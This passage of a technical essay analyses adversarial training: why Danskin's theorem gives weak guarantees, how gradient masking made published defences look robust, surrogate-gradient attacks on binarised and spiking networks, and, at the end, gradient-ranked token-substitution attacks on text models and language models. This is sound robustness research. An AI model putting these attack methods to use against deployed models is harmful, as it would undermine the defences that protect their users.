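| Ordinary, normalised gradients | 88.56% | 53.03% |
| PGD | 88.24% | 26.70% |
| PGD, normalised gradients | 88.59% | 64.45% |
| DDi | 87.90% | 61.07% |

The second row is the most informative. Multiplying all of a model's scores by the same positive number doesn't change any prediction, so the scaled model has the same adversarial examples as the original. The attack failed to find them because the probabilities barely moved when a word changed. This is another form of gradient masking, and Raina and colleagues report that most of the apparent robustness disappears once the attacker rescales the scores. Ordinary training with normalised gradients gets most of the way to DDi's 61.07% without any adversarial training,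 so that figure is little evidence for DDi's directions. The result doesn't show that the earlier gains on images were also only apparent.

### Whether ties matter in practice

One could reply to the counterexample that, at a randomly chosen θ, two separate maxima will almost never have exactly the same loss, and that the corollary holds when there is a single maximiser.

However, the corollary guarantees descent only for a small enough step. Suppose the first perturbation in the two-gradient example has a loss of 1.00 and the second 0.99. The first is now the only maximiser, so −g₁ is a descent direction. But a step of size η along it raises the second loss to 0.99 + 0.5η, which exceeds 1.00 once η is larger than 0.02. A near-tie can therefore do as much harm as an exact tie if the step is large relative to the gap in loss.

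Near-ties seem common, since Mądry and colleagues found separate maxima of nearly equal loss around each image. In his talk on the work of Robey and colleagues, Cevher shows a similar result and says that optimised perturbations are "typically not unique". These results don't establish exact ties, but near-ties also matter when steps are of ordinary length.

Minimising a maximum also tends to produce ties for the worst perturbation. When one perturbation is clearly the worst, training lowers its loss until another is equally bad. The zero weights in the equilibrium of Balcan and colleagues produce exact ties, because the attacker can shift those features in either direction without changing the loss. So ties may be typical of good solutions even if they are rare among random parameters.

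The rarity of kinks doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will work. *Analysis of the Gradient Method with an Armijo-Wolfe Line Search* (2017) recalls a 1975 example in which gradient descent on a convex function never lands on a kink, yet converges to one that isn't optimal. Slightly changing the starting point doesn't prevent this. But the example relies on choosing the exact best length for every step, which adversarial training doesn't do, so it isn't a prediction about networks.

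A better defence of ordinary training is that not every step needs to lower the robust loss. Suppose both losses in the two-gradient example start at 1.00 and are linear in θ, and the step size is 0.1. The attacker returns the perturbation with the higher loss, or the first one if the losses are equal.

| Steps taken | Last step along | Loss at perturbation 1 | Loss at perturbation 2 | Robust loss |
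|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | −g₁ | 0.900 | 1.050 | 1.050 |
| 2 | −g₂ | 0.950 | 0.925 | 0.950 |
| 3 | −g₁ | 0.850 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| 4 | −g₂ | 0.900 | 0.850 | 0.900 |

The robust loss rises on two of the four steps but still falls by 0.1 overall, because the next attack finds the perturbation whose loss a step has raised, and the next step lowers that loss. Four steps of the same size along −v would bring the robust loss to 0.877, which is only slightly better and requires finding both perturbations at every step.

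This zigzag can prevent convergence near the minimum. *Subgradient descent cannot converge for constant step size* (2018) gives the example of |θ|, with the slope at zero set to 1. Starting at θ = α with a step size of α, the method reaches the minimum in one step, moves to −α, returns to 0, and repeats this cycle forever. Starting at α/2, it alternates between α/2 and −α/2 and never reaches the minimum. Smaller steps make the oscillation smaller. Mądry and colleagues saw sharp drops in the CIFAR-10 training loss whenever they reduced the step size, which is consistent with such a zigzag, but ordinary noise from random batches would also produce them.

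A near-tie also does little harm unless the gradients conflict. In the example, g₁ · g₂ is −0.5, so lowering one loss raises the other. Two perturbed versions of the same photograph have the same correct label, so it seems likely that learning to classify one usually helps with the other. That would explain why PGD training works with a single maximiser, though this is a guess.

### Approximate maximisers

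Danskin's theorem assumes an exact inner maximum, but PGD usually finds only a local one. A poor inner solution can mislead training even without a tie. Suppose the first perturbation has a loss of 0.9 and the second a loss of 1.0, and the attack returns the first. A step along −g₁ then raises the robust loss at a rate of 0.5, however small the step. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns more generally that a substantially suboptimal inner solution can make the parameter update misleading, and adds that in practice people generally stop the inner search early.

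Mądry and colleagues try to apply Danskin's theorem even when PGD stops at a local maximum, by choosing a smaller set S′ within S on which this point is the global maximum. The theorem then gives a descent direction for the robust loss over S′. If the point is an adversarial example, the update lowers the loss at that point and so makes progress towards a robust model.

The argument is valid for an isolated maximum, but it proves very little. S′ can always shrink to the single perturbation that the attack returned. The claim then reduces to saying that gradient descent on an example lowers the loss on that example, which is also true of FGSM training, even when that training gives no robustness to PGD. S′ also changes after every update, so training isn't guaranteed to lower any fixed quantity, and nothing limits the loss on the rest of S.

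Mądry and colleagues also point to their experiments, where the loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training, but this loss is not the robust loss. Maini and colleagues are more cautious, noting that the theorem doesn't strictly apply when the inner solution is inexact. They defend the method on the grounds that the trained models are empirically robust to the perturbations used in training.

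If the loss is convex in θ, it's possible to say exactly how much an inexact attack can cost. Let τ be the attack's shortfall, the most by which the loss it finds can fall short of the true maximum. Let δ̂ be the perturbation it returns and ĝ the parameter gradient there. For any other parameters θ′,

φ(θ′) ≥ L(θ′, x + δ̂, y) ≥ L(θ, x + δ̂, y) + ĝ · (θ′ − θ) ≥ φ(θ) − τ + ĝ · (θ′ − θ)

The first inequality holds because δ̂ is one of the attacker's options at θ′, the second because the loss is convex, and the third by the definition of τ. So ĝ is a subgradient of φ up to an error of τ. Let D be the distance from the starting point to the best parameters, G an upper limit on the gradient's length, η the step size and T the number of steps. The standard analysis of subgradient descent tracks the distance to the best parameters, and gives

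lowest robust loss reached − minimum robust loss ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2 + τ

With D = 10, G = 1, η = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the right-hand side is 0.05 + 0.05 + τ. More steps and a smaller step size reduce the first two terms, but nothing in the outer minimisation reduces τ. Ties don't matter, because the argument doesn't require the loss to fall at every step. It does require τ to stay bounded throughout training, and in catastrophic overfitting the shortfall suddenly grows.

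Networks aren't convex in θ, so this bound doesn't cover them. One alternative is to assume that the loss is strongly concave in δ, so that it falls below its maximum by at least μ/2 times the squared distance from the best perturbation. An attack whose loss is within τ of the maximum is then within a distance of √(2τ/μ) from the best perturbation. If the parameter gradient changes by at most K per unit of movement in δ, its error is at most K√(2τ/μ), so making τ 100 times smaller makes this bound 10 times smaller. But strong concavity allows only one maximum, and PGD finds many separate ones around an image, so a network's outer step has no such guarantee over the whole perturbation set.

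*Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* finds that gradients are larger in adversarial training than in ordinary training and vary more between batches. This slows the usual optimiser, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, because its convergence rate depends heavily on the variance. The paper proposes an alternative optimiser that limits how much each example contributes to the average gradient of its batch.

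### What can be proved for linear models

For a linear classifier the attack is exact, so τ is zero, and the robust logistic loss is convex in the weights. But the bound above is uninformative when one linear classifier separates the data under every allowed change. Scaling up that classifier's weights keeps lowering the loss, so no finite weights reach the minimum and D is infinite. Feng and Paudice avoid this problem by comparing the weights at each step with a target that grows along the direction with the largest worst-case margin.

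Their proof that gradient descent turns towards this direction holds for any constant step size, while previous work needed steps exponentially small in the dimension. But convergence is very slow. After t steps, the distance from the best direction is of order ln ln t / ln t, which, ignoring the constant factor, is 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. They give a two-example data set where this rate can't be improved. The robust loss falls roughly as 1/t, with a constant that depends on the data.

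That dependence can be severe. For any budget below 2 and any sufficiently large number of steps T, Feng and Paudice construct a separable data set on which the robust loss after T steps is still above a fixed positive constant, whatever the step size. If training continues forever, the loss rises infinitely often. In ordinary logistic regression, by contrast, the loss eventually falls at every step, and a large step size chosen for the available time can speed up training.

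The data set has one example, with a first coordinate of 2 and 16T⁴ further coordinates, all equal to 1/(4T²). These further coordinates are smaller than the budget, so they are useless to a robust classifier and their weights should be zero. Each update pushes these weights toward zero but overshoots, so they keep changing sign. A single weight does little damage, but there are so many that together they cancel the progress on the first coordinate. This is a worst case that doesn't predict what happens on real data, since for T = 100 the example needs 1.6 billion coordinates.

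The trouble comes from how ties are handled. When a weight is exactly zero, Feng and Paudice follow common software in setting the attacker's shift of that feature to zero. The small feature then looks harmless and useful, and the first update gives it a positive weight. The shortest vector in the convex hull would have a zero in that coordinate, because the attacker could cancel the feature completely. On this data set, starting at zero and using the shortest vector would keep all the useless weights at zero and avoid the oscillation. The later rises in loss occur even between points where the loss is differentiable, which again shows that steps of ordinary length can cause trouble without landing on a tie.

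Feng and Paudice also trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and tracked the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in parameter space. For a smooth loss, gradient descent lowers the loss at every step if the sharpness stays below 2/η. In ordinary training, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and stays near it. In adversarial training, it first rose, then oscillated with a downward trend. Random perturbations didn't have this effect, so a training set that changes at every step doesn't explain the effect by itself.

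The sharpness measurement holds the adversarial examples fixed, so it leaves out the kinks where the worst perturbation changes. Low sharpness therefore doesn't mean that the robust loss falls smoothly. In the |θ| example, the loss at any fixed δ has zero curvature, but gradient descent on |θ| with a constant step can oscillate around the minimum forever.

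## What kind of differentiability the method needs

Adversarial training works well on some models with kinks, even though they are not differentiable everywhere, and some smooth models have gradients that don't help an attack. The requirement is often stated as "a differentiable model", which is too loose to be much help.

### Three separate requirements

The min-max objective itself requires only that every allowed input has a loss and that these losses have a maximum, so it does not need derivatives. A decision tree meets this condition because it has finitely many leaves, and therefore finitely many possible losses on an example.

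The standard algorithm needs more:

- PGD needs an input gradient to choose the direction of each step.
- The outer minimisation needs a parameter gradient to update the model. Danskin's theorem also relies on this gradient, but not on the input gradient.
- PGD needs a continuous perturbation set, or one fine enough to treat as continuous, so that small steps lead to allowed inputs.

Digital photographs meet the last requirement only approximately. With a budget of 8 brightness levels, a pixel has at most 17 allowed values, and rounding PGD's result to a whole level moves it by at most half a level, which rarely matters. But if a pixel can only be black or white, a small step can't reach another allowed value.

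A model can fail one requirement and meet the others, as the table shows.

| Model and input | Useful input gradient | Useful parameter gradient | Small steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network, photographs | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| The same network after coarse rounding of each pixel | No | Yes | Yes |
| Smooth units with weights of −1 or +1 only, photographs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ordinary network, words | Only for the numbers that represent each word | Yes | No |
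| Decision tree, measurements | No | Not for its split points | Yes |

### Differentiable almost everywhere

A ReLU has slope 0 below zero, slope 1 above it, and no derivative at zero. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their networks therefore violate the smoothness condition in Danskin's theorem. They assume that training will never encounter the kinks because these form a set of measure zero, so a point chosen at random from a continuous range has probability zero of landing on one.

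Training can still cross a kink without landing on it, and the gradient jumps when it does. Take a single unit ReLU(wx + b) with x = 1, a target output of 1 and a loss of half the squared error. The gradient with respect to (w, b) is (0, 0) just below the kink and about (−1, −1) just above it, however close the two parameter settings are. *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (Katende, 2025) uses this kind of example to prove that no finite constant limits how fast the gradient can change. Replacing the ReLU with a smooth approximation doesn't avoid the problem, because the required constant grows without limit as the approximation gets closer to the ReLU.

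Katende adds that this doesn't make ReLU training unstable. But it means that many optimisation theorems don't apply. For example, Zhang, Xu and So (2026), in *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity*, assume that such a constant exists and that the inner problem is concave. Adversarial training of a ReLU network generally meets neither condition.

The measure-zero argument is also insufficient because a model can be differentiable almost everywhere and still have no useful gradient. A step function, which outputs 0 below a threshold and 1 above it, has a derivative everywhere except at the threshold. A decision tree's output is constant inside boxes and jumps at their borders, which also have measure zero. In both cases, the input gradient is zero wherever it exists, so PGD would stay at its starting point.

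Unlike a step function, a ReLU network has a continuous loss, and integrating its slope along the straight line from x to x + δ gives the exact difference in loss between the two inputs. For a step function, the same integral across the step is 0 although the output changes by 1, because the entire change happens at the single point that "almost everywhere" excludes.

Even this property isn't enough for an attack, because the slopes that account for the whole change may lie far from the input where the attacker computes the gradient. In catastrophic overfitting, for example, FGSM stops working even though the network has the same ReLU units and is exactly as differentiable as before. The gradient at one point in the ball must help predict where else in the ball the loss is higher, and no textbook definition of differentiability guarantees this.

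### A threshold and its smooth copies

Suppose a model takes one number x and outputs the probability of the wrong label, which is also the loss. The output is 0 when x is below 0.5 and 1 when x is above 0.5. The original input is x = 0.4 and the attacker can change it by up to ε = 0.2, so the attacker can choose any value from 0.2 to 0.6. Every value above 0.5 causes a misclassification.

We can replace the step with a sigmoid, the smooth curve 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − 0.5))). Here k, called the slope, controls how sharply the curve rises. The table compares the sigmoid's output at x = 0.6 with the prediction from its gradient at x = 0.4.

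| Model | Input gradient at 0.4 | Predicted output at 0.6 | Actual output at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, slope 10 | 1.97 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Sigmoid, slope 100 | 0.0045 | 0.00095 | 0.99995 |
| Sigmoid, slope 2000, in single precision | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Step function | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three sigmoids have derivatives of every order at every point. With slope 10, the gradient predicts the effect of the attack fairly well. With slope 2000, the exact gradient is about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁴, which is far too small for single precision to represent, so the computer returns 0, as it does for the step function.

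Slope 100 is a borderline case. FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's sign, so in this model a gradient of 0.0045 works as well as a large one. But a real network has other paths from the input to the output. Suppose one of them adds −0.01x to the loss. At x = 0.4 the total gradient is then about −0.0055, so FGSM moves to 0.2 and raises the loss by 0.002, whereas moving to 0.6 would have raised it by about 0.998. FGSM moves in the worse direction here even though the computed gradient is exact and nonzero.

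A random start helps somewhat. PGD climbs the sigmoid if it starts above about 0.408, which happens 48% of the time. With the step function, the gradient contributes nothing, so PGD succeeds only if the random start is already past the threshold, which happens 25% of the time. The chance of success falls quickly in higher dimensions. If ten pixels must each cross such a threshold, a random start succeeds about once in a million attempts.

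When a steep sigmoid is the last operation in the model, the attacker can drop it and maximise k(x − 0.5) instead, because the sigmoid never reverses the order of two inputs. The slope of this expression is k everywhere, whereas the sigmoid flattens out. This is one reason attacks on the scores often beat attacks on the probabilities. Steep functions in the middle of a network are harder to remove, because later layers combine their outputs.

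Text classifiers give a practical example of smooth masking at the output. For two labels, the predicted probability is a sigmoid of the difference between the two scores, so multiplying the scores by a large constant makes the sigmoid steeper. In the comparison described earlier, Raina and colleagues found that this scaling raises accuracy under word replacement without changing the label predicted for any given input. Under an attack that changes individual characters, it raised accuracy from 20.11% to 65.60%.

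Shrinking the scores also interferes with the attacks, though less. Raina and colleagues scaled one film-review classifier down until its average confidence in its predicted label was 50.00007% on clean reviews and 50.00004% on adversarial ones. Accuracy under the character attack rose to 32.18%, again with every prediction unchanged. Some of their attacks don't use gradients and instead choose replacements based on how much they change the probability. Very high or very low confidence hides that change, so masking can also defeat attacks that rely only on probabilities. An attack that used only the predicted labels would be unaffected.

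### Gradient masking in published defences

The steep sigmoid and the step function are both examples of gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences to see how common it was in practice. The defences came from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. They report circumventing six of these completely and one partially, within the budgets set in the original papers.

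They found several causes of the masking. A defence may contain an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding or image compression. It may make random choices, so a gradient computed for one choice is wrong for the next. Or it may run a long series of computations before classifying the input, which makes gradients shrink to nothing or grow out of control.

| Defence | Source of masking | Accuracy left |
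|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, alone | No useful derivative | 0% |
| Image transformations, alone | No useful derivative, randomness | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | No useful derivative | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomness | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 0% |
| PixelDefend, alone | Long computation | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Long computation | 55% |

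The datasets and budgets differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. "Completely" slightly overstates results of 5% and 9%. The count of seven includes local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of distances between an input and its neighbours. Its creators had proposed it for describing and detecting adversarial examples, and they told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended it as a defence. The main result still holds, because most of the claimed robustness disappeared under better attacks.

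PixelDefend is an example of a defence that can seem impossible to differentiate. Before classifying an image, it uses a generative model to move the image towards a more probable one nearby. The paper reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and argued that an attack through the whole process would be impractical because of vanishing gradients and the computation required. Because the output image is close to the input image, Athalye and colleagues ran the real defence forwards but calculated the gradient as if it left the image unchanged. Accuracy fell to 9%. Combining PixelDefend with adversarial training was no more robust than adversarial training alone.

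The two defences that did not rely on masked gradients both used adversarial training. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031, and a variant that reuses adversarial examples from an earlier network kept 15% at 0.015. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for either defence.

They also list several signs that an attack is failing because of masked gradients:

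- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones, which suggests that the iterative attack gets stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, although a white-box attacker could use any black-box attack.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation still fail on some inputs.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- Larger budgets don't lead to more successful attacks.

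These are warning signs rather than a complete test. A model can show none of them and still have masked gradients.

### Thermometer encoding

The clearest case of masking by a threshold is the defence in *Thermometer Encoding*, which Buckman, Roy and colleagues presented at the same conference. Earlier researchers had attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear, and thermometer encoding was meant to break this linearity. It replaces each brightness value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, the k-th entry is 1 if the brightness exceeds k/10. A brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and 0.72 becomes 1111111000.

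A small change to a pixel either leaves its code unchanged or flips a whole entry. A budget of 0.031 can't alter the code for 0.66, because the pixel stays between 0.6 and 0.7, but it can move a pixel from 0.69 to 0.72, which crosses the level at 0.7. If brightness values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a little over half would be close enough to a level for the attacker to flip an entry. The attacker can therefore flip many entries, but the derivative of every entry is zero almost everywhere.

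The network that takes the code as input is ordinary, so its parameter gradient can be computed as usual, and only the inner maximisation needs a different method. Buckman and colleagues built an attack, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA), that works on the encoded input, and they trained against seven steps of it. They reported that thermometer encoding raised the best accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16% on CIFAR-10, and from 93.20% to 94.30% on MNIST.

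In that evaluation, adversarial examples made for a different network, adversarially trained without the encoding, reduced accuracy to 67%. This black-box attack reduced accuracy more than the white-box attack did, which was already a warning sign.

Athalye and colleagues attacked the pixels directly. In the forward pass they used the real code. In the backward pass they replaced the k-th entry with

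min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1)

for the ten-level version. This quantity grows with slope 1 once the brightness passes k/10, and is zero below that level. The attack can therefore pass the network's derivatives for the active entries back to the pixel. The paper states that rounding this quantity down gives the thermometer code, which looks like a slip, since rounding down would make every entry zero at a brightness of 0.66. Rounding up gives the right code. The slip doesn't affect the derivative that the attack uses.

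| CIFAR-10 network, budget 0.031 | Accuracy under LS-PGA | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, ordinary training | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding, adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

Half the budget cut the accuracy of the network with ordinary training to 1%. This network was no more robust than a standard network without the encoding.

The adversarially trained version kept 30% accuracy, so adversarial training helped, but the same kind of training without thermometer encoding kept 47% in the same study. The encoding therefore made the result about 17 points worse. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of LS-PGA, since the network had learned to resist that attack and could not adapt to a stronger one. Thermometer encoding had removed the strong attack needed both to train the network and to expose the problem. A network trained against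 the new attack might have done better, so the experiment doesn't show that discrete codes are incompatible with adversarial training.

### When a zero gradient is good news

A missing gradient makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't remove them, because the model's prediction at x + δ doesn't depend on whether an attacker can compute a gradient. Thresholds can still produce real robustness. If the input in the one-number example is 0.1 instead of 0.4, the attacker can raise it to at most 0.3, so the output is 0 for every allowed change. The gradient is zero at both inputs, but only the input 0.4 has an adversarial example.

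We can tell these cases apart by comparing the budget with the distance to the threshold. Most pixels in MNIST digits are close to pure black or white. If a model first converts each pixel to black or white at a threshold of 0.5, an attack with a budget of 0.3 can't flip a pixel that starts at 0 or 1, even if it uses a surrogate gradient. Greyer pixels along the edges of the strokes may still be vulnerable. The same conversion would protect far fewer pixels in colour photographs, where values are spread over the whole range.

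*Denoised Internal Models* (2021) describes an attack on models that binarise their inputs in this way. The attack replaces the threshold with a sigmoid and runs five times on the smooth copy, with slopes of 10, 15, 20, 50 and 100. It then moves each changed pixel to 0 or 0.5 wherever this keeps the pixel's binary value the same. Using several slopes is sensible because a gentle sigmoid gives useful gradients over long distances but approximates the threshold poorly. A steep sigmoid is more accurate, but its gradient can nearly vanish, as the table of sigmoids showed.

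### Surrogate gradients and the straight-through estimator

The attack on thermometer encoding used a surrogate gradient, the derivative of a smooth function used in place of that of a threshold or other unhelpful function. Athalye and colleagues call the general attack backward pass differentiable approximation:

1. Run the real model forwards, including its thresholds, and compute the loss.
2. Run backwards through the layers to compute the gradient, replacing the derivative of each threshold with that of a similar smooth function.
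3. Take a PGD step along the result, then run the real model again.

The simplest choice is the straight-through estimator, which treats the threshold as if its output equalled its input, so its derivative is 1. In the one-number example, the gradient at 0.4 is then positive, so the attack moves the input to 0.6 and the real output changes to 1. If the model also has the misleading −0.01x term, the total surrogate gradient is 0.99, which is still positive.

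The attack works better when the forward pass keeps the real threshold. Athalye and colleagues tried using the smooth function in both directions, which amounts to attacking a slightly different model. This was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and completely ineffective against PixelDefend. Even with the real threshold in the forward pass, the attack often needs more steps than usual because its gradients are only approximate.

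A surrogate can also hide an adversarial example. Suppose the model subtracts the output of a threshold at 0.55 from that of a threshold at 0.5, so the result is 1 only between the two. The straight-through estimator gives a gradient of 1 − 1 = 0 for every input, so the attack never moves. Using the derivative of a slope-10 sigmoid for each threshold instead gives a gradient of about 1.97 − 1.49 = 0.48 at an input of 0.4, and small steps in that direction reach the interval between the thresholds. A failed attack with one surrogate is therefore weak evidence that the model is robust.

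Rounding at the input affects only the attack. When thresholds lie between the layers, the weights before them also lose their gradients, so adversarial training needs surrogates for the outer minimisation as well. Danskin's theorem doesn't cover this update, even if the attack finds the exact worst perturbation, because the surrogate isn't the gradient of the loss at that perturbation. *A2SG* (2026), which proposes adaptive surrogates for networks that communicate by pulses, lists formal convergence proofs for surrogate gradients as an open problem.

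### Binarised networks

A binarised network saves memory and computation by using the sign function, another threshold, to restrict its weights and unit outputs to two values, usually −1 and +1. According to *ARBiBench* (2023), a robustness benchmark for such networks, training commonly uses the sign function in the forward pass and a straight-through estimator or similar approximation in the backward pass. In adversarial training, the inner attack also uses this approximation to compute gradients with respect to the pixels.

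Binarised networks looked naturally robust in early results. *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017) suggests that two kinds of gradient masking may explain this. The first comes from large scores, which produce the same overconfidence as in the text classifiers. One network's scores were about four times as large as those of comparable networks with scaled or full-precision weights. An attacker can correct for this, but the second kind, which comes from discontinuous gradients, was harder to overcome. The paper also suggests that binary units can regularise a small network and give it a better decision boundary, so masking may not explain all of the resistance.

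*Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020) checked binarised networks on CIFAR-10 for the warning signs of gradient masking. The binarised networks kept higher accuracy under PGD than their full-precision counterparts, even with 20 random restarts. Increasing the budget made the attack more successful, as it should. But a black-box attack did better than the white-box one, and the results of changing the number of attack steps also pointed to masking. The paper calls this "fake robustness". The restarts did not expose it, probably because they all used the same poor gradient.

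*Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (2018) argues that adversarial training needs a strong attack, and that the discrete structure of a binarised network weakens the usual ones. It therefore uses combinatorial search. In *ARBiBench*, PGD adversarial training of binarised networks gave results similar to no defence. A weak inner attack would explain this, but so would a lack of capacity, since Mądry and colleagues found that small full-precision networks also failed to learn from PGD examples. Because binarisation both reduces capacity and damages the gradient, it is hard to tell which caused the result.

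### Spiking networks

The units in a spiking neural network communicate by pulses, somewhat as nerve cells do. Each unit adds up its input over several time steps in a variable called the membrane potential. When the potential passes a threshold, the unit outputs a 1, called a spike. Otherwise it outputs a 0. Researchers are interested in these networks mainly because they can run on very little energy.

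A spiking neuron's membrane potential has a useful derivative, but its spikes do not. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) describes the usual attack, which unrolls the neuron's states over time and replaces the derivative of each spike with a surrogate in the backward pass.

For example, a unit with a threshold of 1 might keep half of its previous potential at each time step and add the input x. With x = 0.45, its potential over four steps is 0.45, 0.675, 0.788 and 0.844, and it never spikes. With x = 0.55, the potential reaches 1.03 at the fourth step and the unit spikes. A budget of 0.1 is therefore enough to change the output.

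Even when the unit and its adversarial example stay the same, the attack's success depends on the surrogate. The potential at the fourth step has a derivative of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875 with respect to x, so raising x brings the unit closer to a spike. A surrogate that is nonzero within 0.5 of the threshold covers the last three steps and gives a positive gradient, but one that is nonzero only within 0.1 covers none of them and gives a gradient of zero.

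#### The attacker's choice of surrogate

An attacker who obtains a finished network for use rather than training may not know which surrogate its designers used, because the surrogate has no effect on the network's predictions. The attacker doesn't need that surrogate, and may do better with another. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) nevertheless treats not knowing it as an obstacle, and proposes a surrogate that depends on the membrane potential.

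The derivation in that paper's supplement explains surrogates as averages over random draws. For each draw of a random number z, the potential is moved up and down by z times a fixed width δ. The change in the spike between these two positions is multiplied by z and divided by 2δ, and the surrogate is the average of the results over many draws. If z follows a bell curve of width 1, the surrogate is a bell curve of width δ centred on the threshold. This is also the exact derivative of the average spike when the potential contains random noise of that size.

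The width δ therefore determines how far a unit's potential can be from the threshold and still give the attack a useful gradient. At the unit's fourth step, the potential is 0.156 below the threshold, where a width of 0.2 gives a surrogate derivative of about 1.47 and a width of 0.02 gives about 10⁻¹². A very large width is also a problem, because units that no allowed perturbation could flip would then contribute to the gradient.

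Researchers have often used the same surrogate for training and for the attack. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that this can make attacks ineffective and give a false sense of security. The paper runs the attack separately with several surrogates and counts the network as fooled if any of them succeeds. The main version uses ten PGD steps per surrogate, each a quarter of the perturbation budget. The paper also tests Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and an attack designed for spiking networks.

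Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, analyse how strongly different surrogates make gradients vanish. They propose the Adaptive Sharpness Surrogate Gradient, which varies the surrogate's sharpness instead of fixing it in advance. They report that it substantially raises attack success across a range of adversarial training schemes, architectures and neuron types. They conclude that researchers have significantly overestimated the robustness of current spiking networks, and call for more dependable adversarial training.

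This is the thermometer problem again, but inside the network. It also casts doubt on earlier findings that attacks on spiking networks need larger perturbations. Some of that resistance may be real, because a small change may not make a unit far below its threshold fire, but an attack with a narrow surrogate would give the same result.

#### Defences that move units away from the threshold

One recent defence affects both robustness and the gradient. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) identifies units with potentials close to the threshold as a key weakness. Its method, Threshold Guarding Optimization, adds a term to the training loss that pushes potentials away from the threshold, and adds noise to make spiking probabilistic. The paper reports significantly better robustness in standard tests.

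Moving potentials away from the threshold should make the model more robust, because the attacker then needs a larger change to flip a spike. But it also makes surrogate gradients smaller or zero, and the paper presents these sparser gradients as an advantage. A standard attack can't separate the two effects. I'd want to see the attack repeated with wider surrogates and with gradients averaged over the random spikes, along with a search that uses no gradients.

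The method in *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) needs similar care because it combines rounding with randomness at the input, and each of these masked gradients in the 2018 defences. The new method may still be robust, but plain FGSM or PGD is a poor test of it. According to the paper, these attacks and their variants are still the most common ones for spiking networks.

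*Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (2026) describes surrogate gradients as the dominant way to train deep spiking networks and says that they also make the networks susceptible to gradient-based attacks. The second claim needs some qualification. Surrogates give an attacker a convenient gradient, but the attacker can choose a surrogate for any spiking network, however it was trained, so avoiding surrogates in training would not remove the adversarial examples.

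Trying many surrogates on each image is practical in an evaluation but difficult in adversarial training, which has to repeat the attack for every batch. Five surrogates with ten PGD steps each would need 50 backward passes before each parameter update, all of them through every time step of the network. Training with one surrogate takes much less computation, but the network may then learn to keep its potentials where that surrogate is zero, which lowers the training loss even if the adversarial examples remain.

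## Discrete inputs: text and program features

PGD can fail even when every layer of a network is differentiable, because its gradient steps may lead to inputs that nobody can submit. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replace each token with its embedding, a fixed list of numbers. The loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 32,000 embeddings, and a gradient step almost always ends between them, at a point that no text produces. Malware detectors that use yes-or-no features have the same problem. A program either contains a call to some system function (1) or doesn't (0), so a gradient step that changes this feature from 0 to 0.02 gives an input that no program produces.

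Danskin's theorem allows a finite perturbation set, so only the inner maximisation needs a different method.

### Counting the candidates

With a finite perturbation set, the attacker could in principle try every perturbation. Suppose a text has 20 words, each with ten acceptable substitutes. If the attacker changes exactly k words, there are C(20, k) ways to choose them and 10ᵏ ways to replace them.

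| Allowed change | Number of texts |
|---|---|
| At most one word | 201 |
| At most three words | 1,159,201 |
| Any number of words | about 7 × 10²⁰ |
| 20 extra tokens, chosen freely from 32,000 | about 10⁹⁰ |

At 1,000 texts a second, testing every change of up to three words takes 19 minutes, and testing every change of any number of words takes about 21 billion years. Adversarial training would have to repeat the search for every example in every batch. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) gives this exponential growth as the reason an exact search over added tokens takes too much computation for training.

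The count matters only because words interact in their effect on the model's score. If the score were a weighted sum with one term per word, the attacker could choose the best substitute at each position separately, as with the pixels in a linear classifier's input, and 200 evaluations would be enough.

### Ranking substitutions by gradient

The gradient can still show which legal changes look promising. Write E(a) for the embedding of token a, and gᵢ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position i. The attack then works as follows:

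1. Compute gᵢ at every position with one backward pass.
2. For each allowed replacement of a by b, estimate the change in loss as (E(b) − E(a)) · gᵢ.
3. Run the real model on the highest-ranked candidates and keep the one with the highest loss.
4. Repeat from the new text.

With 20 free positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a single backward pass lets the attacker rank about 640,000 substitutions and test only a few hundred of them.

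This attack can only underestimate the true discrete maximum, because every loss it reports comes from a legal input. It misses changes that only work together. Suppose there are two yes-or-no features, both 0 at the start, and setting them changes the loss by

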